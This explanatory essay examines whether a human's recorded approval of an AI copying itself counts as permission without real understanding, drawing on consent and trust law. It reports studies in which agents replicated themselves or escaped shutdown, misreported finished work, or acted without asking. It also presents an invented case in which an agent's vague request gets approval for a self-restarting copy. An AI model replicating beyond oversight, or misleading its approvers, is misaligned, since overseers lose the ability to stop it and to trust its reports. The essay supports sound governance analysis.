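# Informed and nominal human approval of AI self-copying

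## The rule that AI may copy itself only with human approval

Several proposals for governing AI include a rule that an AI system may copy itself only if a human approves. Self-copying, which much of the literature calls self-replication, means that an AI system causes another working copy of itself to exist. A working copy consists of the trained model plus the software and access it needs to run. The approver is the person who allows or refuses the copy, and the requesting AI is the system that asks.

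The rule is mostly meant to preserve people's ability to stop an AI system. An operator can halt a program that runs in one place by switching it off there. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that this no longer works when an agent spreads by itself, because someone then has to disable every copy. An approval step lets a person refuse while there is still only one system to switch off.

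### Where the rule comes from

The best-known version of this rule dates from March 2024, when computer scientists and governance researchers from China and the West met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The Safe AI Forum, a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, hosted the meeting with the Beijing Academy of AI. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the participants, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The participants agreed on a statement on the first day and presented it on the second to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic by FAR.AI's account.

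IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines that no AI system should be able to cross. The first rules out any AI with the power to make copies or better versions of itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This rule covers both making exact copies and building new AI systems of similar or greater ability. Deceiving designers and regulators is a separate red line. The signatories would require developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross these lines.

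Others took up the idea. The World Economic Forum (2025) included "unauthorized self-replication" among the behaviours it would rule out. In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, a group of civil society organisations launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which urges governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it. One of the organisers' examples, which they credit to senior Chinese and US scientists, is a ban on developing or deploying AI systems capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves "without explicit human authorization". However, the campaign endorses no specific red line and leaves the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. A year after the launch, the organisers jointly issued AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which takes up the other half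 of the Beijing sentence and calls for limits on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems.

The two wordings are close, but the Beijing one includes the word "assistance," which implies that a human has to do some part of the work as well as agree to it. The Global Call version drops this. Both require the approval to be explicit, which excludes silence and presumed consent, and to come from a human, which excludes approval by a second AI system. Neither text specifies who may approve, what that person has to know, or whether an approval still stands if the request was misleading.

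### What a copy consists of

The core of an AI model is its weights, the billions of numbers set during training and stored in files that do nothing until other software loads them. To get a working agent, an operator also needs inference software, which runs the weights and produces the model's output, and a harness, which turns that output into actions such as running commands or editing files. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines a complete replica as the model weights, the application code and the runtime environment, which is the supporting software that the code needs. Air and colleagues give a similar list, which consists of the weights, the inference software, the harness and the prompt that gives the agent its instructions.

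A copy also needs computing power, usually rented processors that somebody pays for. Its credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let a program read a database, start machines or spend money, largely determine what it can do there. Without them, a copy can calculate but has little access to other systems. If it carries the original's credentials, it has the same access as the original.

Not every agent can make a full copy of itself. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their main models on their own servers, and a customer's agent only sends queries to them. When Air and colleagues tested Claude and GPT models, the agents therefore had to copy the weights of a different model, one of the Qwen series. That model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the weights for anyone to download. A company that hosts an open-weight model has the whole model,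 so an agent running there may be able to reach every part of it. Air and colleagues found that once such a copy is complete, it depends on nothing outside the machine it runs on.

A weaker form of copying happens every day. When a service gets busy, its operators start another instance (one more running process of the same software) on machines they already control. The new instance shares the monitoring and off switch of the others. If an AI agent starts it, this is still self-copying, and the Beijing rule, read literally, applies, even though this is very different from placing a full copy somewhere else.

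Liu and colleagues told AI agents to keep a service available while an automated process kept shutting down its instances. An agent could add instances to the existing deployment, the group that an operator manages as a unit, or create a separate deployment that the shutdown process did not reach. One Mistral model launched at least one new instance in every run but never succeeded in creating a separate deployment. A large Qwen model launched new instances in 80% of runs and also never succeeded in creating a separate deployment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its extended thinking turned off, managed both in 70% of runs. Since the researchers had instructed the agents to keep the service running, these results are weak evidence about what models would do unprompted. They do show that a model can add instances without succeeding in creating a separate deployment. Because only the separate deployment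 escaped the shutdown process, an approver would want to know whether the switch that stops the original will also stop the new copy.

In tests by Air and colleagues on deliberately vulnerable machines, open-weight models produced working replicas of themselves in up to 33% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 produced working replicas from Qwen's weights in 81% (both figures exclude refusals). In the Anthropic study *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) found that GLM-5.2 and stronger models can replicate end to end in simplified evaluations. Success rates on the self-replication tests of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

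Both texts concern what a system is *able* to do, so taken literally they would forbid any system that could copy itself without permission, even one that never had. Given these results, some models already available for public download would probably fail that standard. On the looser reading, which gives the approver something to decide, a system may have the ability as long as it waits for approval before using it.

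Companies have meanwhile loosened their policies on autonomous replication. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic's safety policy once treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version drops it from those thresholds, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release. Enforcement of the approval rule may therefore depend largely on the permission prompt in the agent's own software, which an operator can turn off, as Air and colleagues did for their tests.

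### Nominal and informed approval

A nominal approval is a recorded yes that the approver gave without understanding, without deliberation or under manipulation. An informed approval is a yes from someone who understands the material facts, has weighed the decision and has not been manipulated. A fact is material if a reasonable approver would want to weigh it before deciding. Manipulation influences a person by bypassing or subverting their judgement instead of informing it.

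A single failure is enough to make an approval nominal. The approver may have every fact on the screen but click without thinking, or may think hard about a description that leaves out the main point. In both cases the log records a name, a time and the word "approved", just as it would for an informed approval, so an auditor who checks only whether an approval exists cannot tell informed approvals from nominal ones.

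Whether an approval is informed or nominal depends on the approver's state of mind when deciding, not on the outcome. An informed approver can weigh everything properly and still permit a copy that later does damage, and a careless click may turn out to be harmless. A validity condition is something that must be true of an approval for it to count as permission. The Beijing and Global Call wordings set hardly any such conditions beyond requiring that approval be explicit and come from a human.

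*Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (The Future Society, 2026) summarises a closed-door discussion of AI red lines among 76 experts from 16 countries, held in London in December 2025. One prediction was that governments and leading AI companies would cite national security and the race with China to claim that "superficial human oversight" is enough to escape the constraints. Another was that capable models might persuade people to grant them access to infrastructure that a rule denies them. The organisers did not attribute the remarks, so it is impossible to tell how many participants held either view. Both predictions describe ways a human approval requirement could fail, since an institution may accept token approval and an AI system may be able to obtain it. Some draft laws already mention nominal human involvement.

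### The region B request

An invented case makes the gap easier to see. A company hosts an open-weight model and runs an agent on it. The agent is migrating data from an old database to a new one, and an employee supervises the job. Partway through, this appears on the employee's screen:

> Scale worker to region B? Approve / Deny

In cloud computing, to scale something is to run more of it, a worker is a process that handles part of a job, and a region is a location where a provider keeps data centres. An engineer would reasonably read this as a request for extra capacity at another site until the migration is finished, but approving it would do much more than add that capacity.

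| | What an engineer would expect | What a yes does |
|---|---|---|
| What starts | One more instance of the worker | A full copy of the agent, with weights, software and credentials |
| Where it runs | The account the company already uses for the job | A second account |
| If someone stops it | It stays stopped | It restarts automatically |
| Further copies | Each needs a new request | It can start them itself |
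| When the migration ends | It shuts down | It keeps running |

The screen shows none of the facts in the right-hand column, though all of them are material. It would still be hard to find a false word in the prompt, because the agent is trying to run more of the same software in region B.

Suppose the employee clicks Approve after two seconds. A human has explicitly authorised the action before it happened, and the system has logged the click. On its face, this meets the Global Call wording. It may also meet the Beijing wording, if a click counts as assistance. But the approval is nominal, because the employee thought they were agreeing to some temporary capacity and didn't know they were approving a lasting copy that could restart itself.

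A mistaken Approve also does more harm than a needless Deny. A needless Deny slows the migration, and the agent can ask again with a better explanation. After a mistaken Approve, the company has to find a second account, disable an automatic restart, cancel credentials and trace an unknown number of further copies. The number of copies is likely to grow the longer the mistake goes unnoticed.

The agent in this case need not be scheming. It may have instructions to finish by Friday, and the second account may have spare capacity. Liu and colleagues gave their agents no goal beyond keeping a service available, and some of them still created separate deployments. The employee need not be lazy either, because even a conscientious person would learn nothing more from rereading that prompt.

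The case can also go wrong if the prompt lists all five facts but the employee does not know what a credential is, or if the employee understands all five but is reviewing the sixtieth request of the afternoon.

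## What an approval is for, and whether an explicit yes is enough

An approval is meant to permit an act and make a person answerable for it, and also to stop requests that ought to be refused. In the region B case, the employee's click gave permission and put a name in the log, but it did nothing to screen the request.

An approval process can do either job, screening requests or making a person answerable for them, without doing the other. Suppose an agent asks to copy itself 100 times in a year, and a careful person would refuse five of those requests. An approver who says yes to everything leaves a complete record of who approved each copy, but the five bad copies still run. A program that blocked those five would be a much better filter, but no person would have agreed to the other 95 or have to answer for them. People who ask for *human* approval presumably want both.

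*AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for AI agents, gives two jobs to one function, RequestHumanApproval. The function interrupts a high-risk action so that the user or owner can check whether it matches what they want and how much risk they accept. It then records the answer, who gave it, how far it extends and which version of the policy applied. Software can guarantee the interruption and the record, but the check depends on the person and what they can see. The region B prompt had a problem described in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on the design of approval prompts: the information needed to judge an agent's action may lie outside the action.

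### Two senses of informed consent

Medicine has had the same problem with signed consent forms for decades. Some health professionals say "consenting the patient" when they mean getting a form signed. In their chapter *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) argue that people use "informed consent" to mean two quite different things.

One sense of informed consent is autonomous authorisation. A patient gives it by intentionally authorising a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others. A patient who merely submits to a doctor's order, as a child submits to a spanking from the school principal, has assented but not authorised anything. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, people who authorise an act take responsibility for it and give someone else the authority to carry it out, and they must understand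 that they are doing both.

The other is effective consent, which is whatever satisfies the institution's rules. These rules mostly govern the person who asks, and cover things like what a doctor must disclose, whether a witness must be present, and how long everyone must wait. Institutions can check these things much more easily than they can check a patient's understanding.

Either kind of consent can occur without the other. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, a 19-year-old who decides to give a kidney to her injured twin after long talks with the transplant team. Carol understands the operation and freely authorises it, but her consent is not effective because her state's legal age for consenting to surgery is 21. They also describe the reverse case, a North Carolina statute under which a signed form counts as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information,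 even if the patient did not. If the patient received no information, the consent is still valid as long as a reasonable person would have agreed.

The same grid works for self-copying.

| | The yes satisfies the rules | The yes does not satisfy the rules |
|---|---|---|
| The approver understands and freely authorises the copy | An informed approval that counts | An engineer who knows exactly what the copy will do, but has no authority to approve it |
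| The approver does not | The region B click | A click by someone who had no authority and no idea |

An informed approval roughly corresponds to autonomous authorisation, and a nominal approval to a consent that is effective without being autonomous. But informed approval as defined here also requires the approver to have weighed the decision. Faden and Beauchamp's definition does not separately require deliberation, so a patient who understands an operation and agrees to it on a whim has still given informed consent. Patients may be entitled to decide this way even if approvers are not.

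Faden and Beauchamp confine the term "informed consent" to medicine and research because its history lies there. But they accept that someone could broaden it to cover any substantially autonomous authorisation, such as hiring an agent.

### The argument against nominal approval

The case for saying that the region B click breaks the rule, despite meeting its wording, has three premises:

1. The rule exists so that human judgement decides whether a copy is made.
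2. A nominal approval contains no such judgement.
3. An act that lacks what gives a rule its point does not satisfy the rule.

So a nominal approval does not satisfy the rule. The argument is valid, but each premise is open to objection and needs some revision.

#### Does the rule exist for the sake of judgement?

The Beijing statement and the Global Call don't explain why the approval has to be human. One interpretation is that the signatories wanted a clear line, because a red line is of little use if nobody can tell when someone has crossed it. An inspector can check a log for a yes, and governments that distrust each other will more easily agree to rules they can check.

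This is a good argument for requiring a recorded yes, but a weaker one for thinking that the record is all anyone wanted. The legal theorist Lon Fuller observed in 1941 that formalities in contract law serve several purposes at once. CALI's *Bargain or Gift?*, a chapter of a contracts textbook, summarises his view that a formality supplies evidence that an agreement exists and also checks rash promises by making people stop before they bind themselves. A two-second click provides evidence of an approval but does little to prevent a rash one.

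Asking a person before each copy makes sense mainly if that person might say no. Another possible purpose is to make someone accountable for each copy, but a law could do that without a prompt by naming the responsible person in advance. Aviation already works this way. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) quotes a US regulation that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft, and it applies without the pilot having to approve anything.

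A recorded yes may also put the blame on the wrong person. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is held responsible for a failure they had little power to prevent. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was in the steam generator tank. Operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. Managers had also told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline attributing the accident primarily to human error.

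When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian as a person and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's system was driving.

These people were operating machines rather than answering permission requests, and Elish studied public blame, not legal liability. Still, the region B employee is in a similar position, because they acted on a display that left out important facts, and investigators would find their name in the log on the first day. Elish expects crumple zones to form especially right after a publicised accident. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time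 those accidents became public, months of inquiry had placed the fault with the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer.

Others have since applied the idea to AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, lists "human-in-the-loop" arrangements among the ways liability shifts to users and contractors while providers disclaim downstream harm. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), about agents that hand tasks to other agents, warns against adding people to the chain "merely to absorb liability".

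When a patient authorises surgery, the surgeon takes on responsibility for doing it properly, so the two share responsibility. An AI system that asks to copy itself can't take on responsibility in that sense, so its share falls on the approver or the company.

In *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd argues that the conditions that defeat a person's consent, such as insanity or duress, are the same ones that excuse a wrongdoer from blame. She also argues that to consent to an act, a person must intend the features that would make it wrongful without consent. The region B employee intended some extra capacity but had no intention about a lasting copy. If Hurd is right, the employee did not consent to the copy and can't be answerable for it in the way that someone who knowingly authorised it would be. The employee may still be to blame for answering carelessly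 if a better look would have revealed the problem, but that carelessness doesn't turn the answer into an authorisation.

So the premise holds in a weaker form. The rule can also serve accountability and clarity, but requiring the AI to ask first has little point unless someone's judgement can lead to a refusal.

#### How much judgement does a nominal approval contain?

A nominal approval can still involve judgement. The region B employee judged that some temporary capacity was acceptable, which was a sensible answer to a different question. A manipulated approver may spend an hour reasoning carefully from premises that the requesting AI supplied. These approvals lack adequate judgement *about the copy*.

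"Adequate" is a matter of degree. Faden and Beauchamp require only substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control, since requiring full autonomy would disqualify nearly everybody. They also treat competence to consent as a continuum with no natural break, so institutions have to choose a cut-off. An approver who knows that the copy will run in a second account but has forgotten that it restarts itself is somewhere in the middle. Any rule that requires judgement therefore has to state how much, and some approvals will fall just above or below the cut-off.

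Another difficulty is that nobody can observe judgement directly. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), a paper on how systems of several agents handle permissions, argues that an authorisation carries an estimate of what the user intends, not a verified fact, because the user's state of mind is hidden. A system can check with certainty whether an action stays within set limits, but not whether the person wanted it, although developers often use "verified" for both.

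This limits what software can confirm at the moment of the click, but people can sometimes establish afterwards that the approver exercised no judgement. In the English case of *Turner v Turner* (1983), trustees had for many years signed every document their solicitors put before them. The evidence made it plain that they had not read or understood three deeds they signed and did not know they had a choice, so the judge found that they had never considered the matter.

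#### Does an act without the point of the rule satisfy the rule?

This is wrong as a general claim about rules. Whether a driver has broken a speed limit depends on how fast they were going, not on whether that speed was safe. Rules exist partly to spare people from arguing about their purpose in every case. In many areas, the law accepts a formal act as enough. A signature usually binds a person who did not read the contract, and the North Carolina statute treats patients similarly.

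In *Turner v Turner*, however, the trustees had only appeared to make a decision. Mervyn Davies J held that trustees who exercise a power have a duty to consider, and that a court will declare an appointment void if they exercised the power in form but not in substance.

The difference is plausibly due to who bears the consequences. People who sign contracts without reading them mostly harm themselves, and the other party needs to rely on the signature. A trustee's signature affects other people's interests, and those people rely on the trustee to think before signing. If so, the premise should cover only rules that give someone the power to decide for others. Whether the approval of self-copying falls under such a rule depends on how much an approver resembles a patient.

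Even the narrower premise leaves room for a dispute about wording. A lawyer could argue that the region B click satisfies the rule as written and that the drafters should have written a better one. That argument would support adding the conditions to the text, but it would hardly justify accepting the click as sufficient.

### Where the comparison with patients breaks down

Consent is powerful because people can give up claims over their own bodies, homes and property. In Hurd's examples, it turns a trespass into a dinner party and a theft into a gift. Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, describe consent as a communicative transaction in which a person waives certain obligations, prohibitions or rights in a controlled and specific way. People can waive only their own claims. Dempsey accordingly holds that when valid consent transforms an act, the act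 no longer wrongs *the person who consented*.

An adult who understands the risks can refuse an operation that would save their life, even if the choice is foolish, and the doctor has to respect this because the life is the patient's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* states this rule for a person's body and private sphere, with the qualification "absent severe jeopardy for third parties".

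Approving a self-copying request often puts third parties at risk. The region B copy holds credentials to a database that presumably contains other people's records, and any further copies it starts may end up on machines whose owners were never asked. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of open problems, asks whose consent governs an agent's effects on people who never dealt with it. Even a fully informed employee can't waive those people's claims.

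Hurd accepts that consent sometimes gives a "stained permission", meaning that the act is still wrong in some sense but the person who consented had a right to allow it. Someone who approves an AI's self-copying has no such right over strangers, so they can't give this kind of permission on strangers' behalf either.

A trustee may be a better model. Trustees must use their powers for the benefit of others, and the law governs how they make decisions. According to a summary by barristers at Wilberforce Chambers, Lord Walker said in the UK Supreme Court case *Pitt v Holt* that the wishes of the settlor (the person who set up the trust) are always relevant, but that the trustees' decision would be open to serious question if those wishes displaced all independent judgement. An approver could similarly consider a manager's wish to finish the migration by Friday, and the requesting AI's recommendation,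 without letting either replace their own judgement.

Trustees also have to decide for the right sort of reason. In *Klug v Klug* (1918), a case mentioned in the same summary, a trustee refused to use a power in her daughter's favour because she disapproved of her son-in-law. She had never considered the daughter's welfare, and so had not properly exercised her discretion. Under the trustee model, a refusal can therefore be improper, just as an approval can.

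The two models also differ on blanket permission. Faden and Beauchamp think that a patient can autonomously authorise a doctor to make every decision about treatment. On the patient model, an approver could likewise allow an agent to copy itself whenever it sees fit. Trustees generally can't hand over their discretion unless the trust or the law allows it, so such an approval would fail on the trustee model. But no approver can review every detail, and Manson and O'Neill argue that even medical consent can never be fully specific or fully explicit. The practical question is how much an approver may leave open. For self-copying, the obvious thing to specify is whether further copies are allowed.

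The approver can also be compared to a licensing official who decides whether a company may store explosives near a town. The official applies standards that others have set and can usually be made to give reasons, but does not waive the town's rights. This comparison suits a system in which a regulator or a safety team handles the requests, whereas the trustee comparison seems closer to an employee with wide discretion.

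Both models suggest adding a reasonableness condition, under which an approval counts only if a reasonable approver could have given it on the same facts. Without this condition, an approval would be valid even if an engineer gave it out of curiosity, fully understanding that the copy would spread beyond anyone's control. The danger is that whoever reviews the approval will use hindsight to replace the approver's judgement with their own. A modest version would limit this risk by voiding only approvals that no reasonable person could have given.

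The patient model is still useful in some cases. If a company copies an agent onto its own isolated machine, with no outside access and a working off switch, the company bears nearly all the risk and may choose to take it, even unwisely. The further a copy can act beyond its owner's control, the more the approver is deciding for other people.

### The case for accepting an explicit yes

The best argument for letting an explicit yes suffice is that people need to be able to rely on an approval. If an approval could be void because the approver was tired or misunderstood a term, an operator who asked properly and received a yes could never be sure of having permission. Disputes would arise mostly after something had gone wrong, when everyone involved has a motive to say they did not understand.

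Some theories of consent support this emphasis on what people communicate. In the Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an introductory series for law students, Lawrence Solum favours the view that consent is an act of communication, because it sounds odd to say that someone consented to an operation but told nobody. He notes, however, that most jurisdictions define legal consent as a mental state. In *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, Miller and Wertheimer (2011) argue that valid consent in clinical research depends on whether the transaction was fair, rather than on autonomous authorisation.

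The Massachusetts case of *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.* (1891) shows the appeal of this. A woman joined a line of immigrants who were receiving smallpox vaccinations and held out her arm, without realising that she would get an injection. The doctor had no reason to doubt her agreement. Hurd (2005), in *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, a review of a book on consent, thinks a court may rightly acquit the doctor, but as excused rather than justified. In Hurd's view, the injection still violated the woman's rights because she had not chosen it, but the doctor was not to blame. Many lawyers would go further and call the injection justified.

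These arguments give little support for relying on the region B click. The doctor did not cause the woman's mistake, but the requesting AI wrote the prompt that misled the employee. Under a theory based on communication, what matters is what the employee said yes to, which was extra capacity. Under one based on fair dealing, what matters is how the agent asked. An excuse also settles only whether to blame whoever relied on the yes, while the people who proposed the rule were worried about the copy.

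Requiring an explicit yes is better than nothing, because it prevents an agent from copying itself with no human involved. It may be enough when the copy is an extra instance on the same machines, under the same off switch.

### The case for validity conditions

Those who want validity conditions can accept that institutions see only outward signs, as Faden and Beauchamp do. They use autonomous authorisation as the benchmark for judging rules of effective consent. Other things being equal, they prefer the set of rules that produces more truly informed consents, accepts fewer uninformed ones (false positives) and rejects fewer informed ones (false negatives). They don't think a minimum percentage of truly informed consents can be set rationally.

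A rule could require only a click, or it could require a click on a request that states the five facts missing from the region B prompt. The second rule would very likely reduce false positives like region B. It would also create some false negatives, for instance when an engineer who already knows all five facts approves a request with one field blank. Both are errors under Faden and Beauchamp's test, which doesn't rank them. For self-copying, a false positive usually does far more harm than a false negative, as the region B case showed.

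Faden and Beauchamp accept that institutions setting such rules may weigh efficiency and fairness to the people who must follow them. A morally acceptable set of rules can depart considerably from the benchmark, but whoever defends the departure has the burden of proof. A company that accepts a click alone as approval for self-copying would therefore have to justify doing so, and speed would be a weak justification if nobody could easily switch off the copy.

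### The case against relying on approval

A more pessimistic view is that no approval is enough, however carefully someone words the prompt. The best evidence for this view comes from government. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe such oversight and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. He also found that the policies therefore legitimize faulty algorithms, give a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility.

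The policies Green criticised are still popular. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, says that keeping a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in US plans for AI in government. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, was more sceptical, and its guidance (EDPS, 2025) has a section on flawed assumptions about human oversight of automated decisions.

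If approvers can't filter requests, one response is to bar AI systems from copying themselves. A workable ban would probably have to cover only copies outside the existing deployment. Another response is to keep the weights and credentials out of the agent's reach, so that it can't make a full copy even if someone approves one. This is attractive because it doesn't depend on a tired person reviewing requests. But barriers fail too, as the hacking agents tested by Air and colleagues showed, and someone still has to approve opening them, though that person probably faces fewer requests and has more time.

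Green's evidence is about people who oversee algorithms in government, so it doesn't quite show that approval of self-copying is hopeless. A rare request to make one copy may be easier to judge than a steady stream of automated recommendations. Reviewers of AI agents do often approve what they should refuse, but how often varies with the conditions they work under.

Green's own proposal also keeps human oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review that justification before the agency could go ahead. An equivalent rule for self-copying would let a company rely on an approval step only after showing that its approvers refuse requests like the one for region B.

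## What the approver must be told, and by whom

The employee in the region B case had no reason to refuse, because nothing on the screen showed what was wrong with the request. Disclosure means giving the approver the material facts before they decide. Whether the approver understands those facts is a separate matter. Courts have spent decades working out how much doctors must disclose to patients, and most of their conclusions also apply to AI self-copying.

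### How much doctors have to disclose

In the early 1970s, most American courts that had considered the issue required a doctor to mention a risk only if other doctors in the community usually mentioned it.

The D.C. Circuit, a US federal appeals court, rejected this standard in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old typist with back pain, had spinal surgery and became paralysed from the waist down soon afterwards. His surgeon had not told him that roughly 1% of these operations lead to paralysis. The surgeon thought mentioning the risk was bad practice because it might deter patients from surgery they needed.

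The judges doubted that doctors had any real custom about what to tell patients. An expert witness might present a personal opinion as the custom, or a court might mistake the absence of a custom for a custom of silence. More fundamentally, they objected that the choice belongs to the patient, so doctors shouldn't decide how much the patient knows. They held instead that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant when deciding. Doctors have to cover the hazards of the treatment, the alternatives, and the likely result of doing nothing. But the judges refused to require "full" disclosure, since nobody can discuss every remote risk, and they saw no need for doctors to mention dangers most people already know, such as infection.

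The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) also takes account of the particular patient. Mrs Montgomery, who had diabetes, faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician said she did not mention this because most diabetic women told of it would ask for a caesarean. The baby was injured. The court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find it significant, or if the doctor knows or ought to know that *this* patient would. It took the second half of the test from an Australian case about a woman already blind in one eye, for whom a small risk to the other eye mattered far more than it would to most people.

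The judges added that no percentage can determine when a risk is material, because that also depends on how bad the harm would be, what the patient stands to gain and what else is available. According to Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023), a barristers' note on a later decision by the same court, doctors use professional judgement to decide which alternatives are reasonable, but they may not present only the option they prefer.

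### The material facts about a copy

The region B prompt is fairly ordinary by current custom. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 commercial and open-source agent systems, 15 of which ask for approval while the agent is working. Some ask little more than "Allow this action?" by default. Many show the raw command on a single line, which a programmer may be able to judge but most other people can't. A few show more, such as a comparison of a file before and after the proposed change. If custom set the standard, the companies that sell agents would decide how much their customers are told, which is very close to what the D.C. Circuit objected to.

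A reasonable approver would want to know more than this. Applying the headings from *Canterbury* (hazards, alternatives and the result of doing nothing) to a copy gives a list of eight material facts.

| Material fact | Why an approver would weigh it | In the region B prompt |
|---|---|---|
| How many copies will start | Each is one more system to find and stop | Implies one |
| Where they will run | Another account may lie outside the company's monitoring | Region given, second account missing |
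| What access they will have | Credentials determine what a copy can read, change and spend | Missing |
| How long they will run | A copy may outlast the job that justified it | Missing |
| Whether they can copy themselves again | One yes may lead to any number of copies | Missing |
| How someone can stop them | The existing off switch may not work on them | Missing |
| Why a copy is needed | Without a purpose there is no benefit to set against the risk | "Scale" hints at extra capacity |
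| What the alternatives are | A safer option may do the same job | Missing |

The prompt gives half of one fact and implies two others. The missing facts matter more in combination. A copy that restarts itself is a nuisance if it runs under the company's own account and can't make more copies, but stopping it becomes a serious problem if it can also start further copies from an account that nobody watches.

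A request to self-copy would need to make clear whether approval covers one copy or also covers later ones, because existing products already get the duration of permissions wrong. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Once a user had given Claude Cowork access to a folder, they found no way to withdraw that access inside the app, and an old session still had it when reopened. With the Claude chatbot set to "Needs approval", the system sometimes allowed an action without asking. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their original instructions.

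The alternatives matter because an agent that offers only a copy or a refusal has already narrowed the approver's choice. The region B job might have run on a larger machine in the same account. If nothing had been done, it might have finished on Monday instead of Friday. Under the approach in *McCulloch*, an engineer's judgement could settle which options are realistic, but the request would still have to include options besides the one the agent favours.

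The second half of the *Montgomery* test can add to the list. Suppose the employee had told the agent at the start that customer records must stay in the country. The location of region B would then be material, even if most approvers wouldn't care where a data centre is.

The disclosure standard is stricter for approvers than for patients. The UK Supreme Court accepts that a patient may decline to hear about the risks, but the patient's decision is theirs alone. An approver who decides on behalf of others, as a trustee does, can hardly decline to hear what might happen to those people. For the same reason, a fact should probably count as material if the people affected, such as customers whose records the copy can read, would care about it, even if the approver's company would not.

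An omission need not void an approval, however. Under *Canterbury*, a patient who sues over an undisclosed risk wins damages only if the risk led to harm and a prudent person who knew of it would have declined the treatment. The harm requirement makes sense for compensation but not for permission, because a company needs to know whether it has permission before anything goes wrong. The prudent-person requirement is more useful, since it lets an approval stand if the omitted fact would not have changed a prudent approver's answer. A blank field about a copy's purpose might be harmless when everyone involved already knows the purpose, but knowing about the second account in region B would very likely have changed the answer.

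### Who writes the description

The doctors in both cases kept quiet about a risk because they thought patients who knew of it might choose wrongly. An agent told to finish a job by Friday is under similar pressure, since the fact most likely to make the approver refuse is also the one most likely to delay the job if disclosed.

The D.C. Circuit accepted that the content of a disclosure must initially come from the doctor, because usually only the doctor can identify the dangers. AI agents are often in the same position, because they have worked out the plan and the approver has not. But a patient can sue a doctor who conceals a risk. The requesting AI faces nothing comparable, even though it often writes the description the approver uses to judge its request.

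The approver also cannot be relied on to ask the right questions. In *Montgomery*, the judges called it unreal to expect questions from a patient who may not know there is anything to ask about. The region B prompt gives an engineer no reason to wonder about a second account.

Much recent evidence shows that agents describe their own work inaccurately. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents in its tests left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, found that 10.3% of the user reports involved an agent misdescribing what it had done, another 3.2% a false account of its environment, and 3.1% a false account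 of its tools or abilities.

These figures concern reports on finished work, whereas a copying request describes a future action. Agents may describe their plans more accurately than their results, though *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. Across 5,851 real programming sessions, agents' reports covered only a small share of what the agents had done, and when an agent departed from its plan, its report was closer to the plan than its actions were. An approver who reads such a report before the next request may therefore be relying on a plan that the agent has already dropped.

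The way a request is described can decide whether it is approved. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) gave 15 language models acting as approvers two descriptions of the same harmful request. All 15 approved it when the agent wrote the description and refused it when trusted software generated the description from the action itself. The approvers were models, so this doesn't show how often people would be misled.

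The company can usually establish most of the eight facts from its own systems, without relying on the agent. These include which account a copy would run in, which credentials it would carry, whether it would restart automatically and whether it could start more machines. The purpose and the alternatives are harder to establish because they depend on the agent's reasoning. A request could present those two as the agent's claims, separate from the facts the company has checked.

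### What happened in 290 cases of file damage

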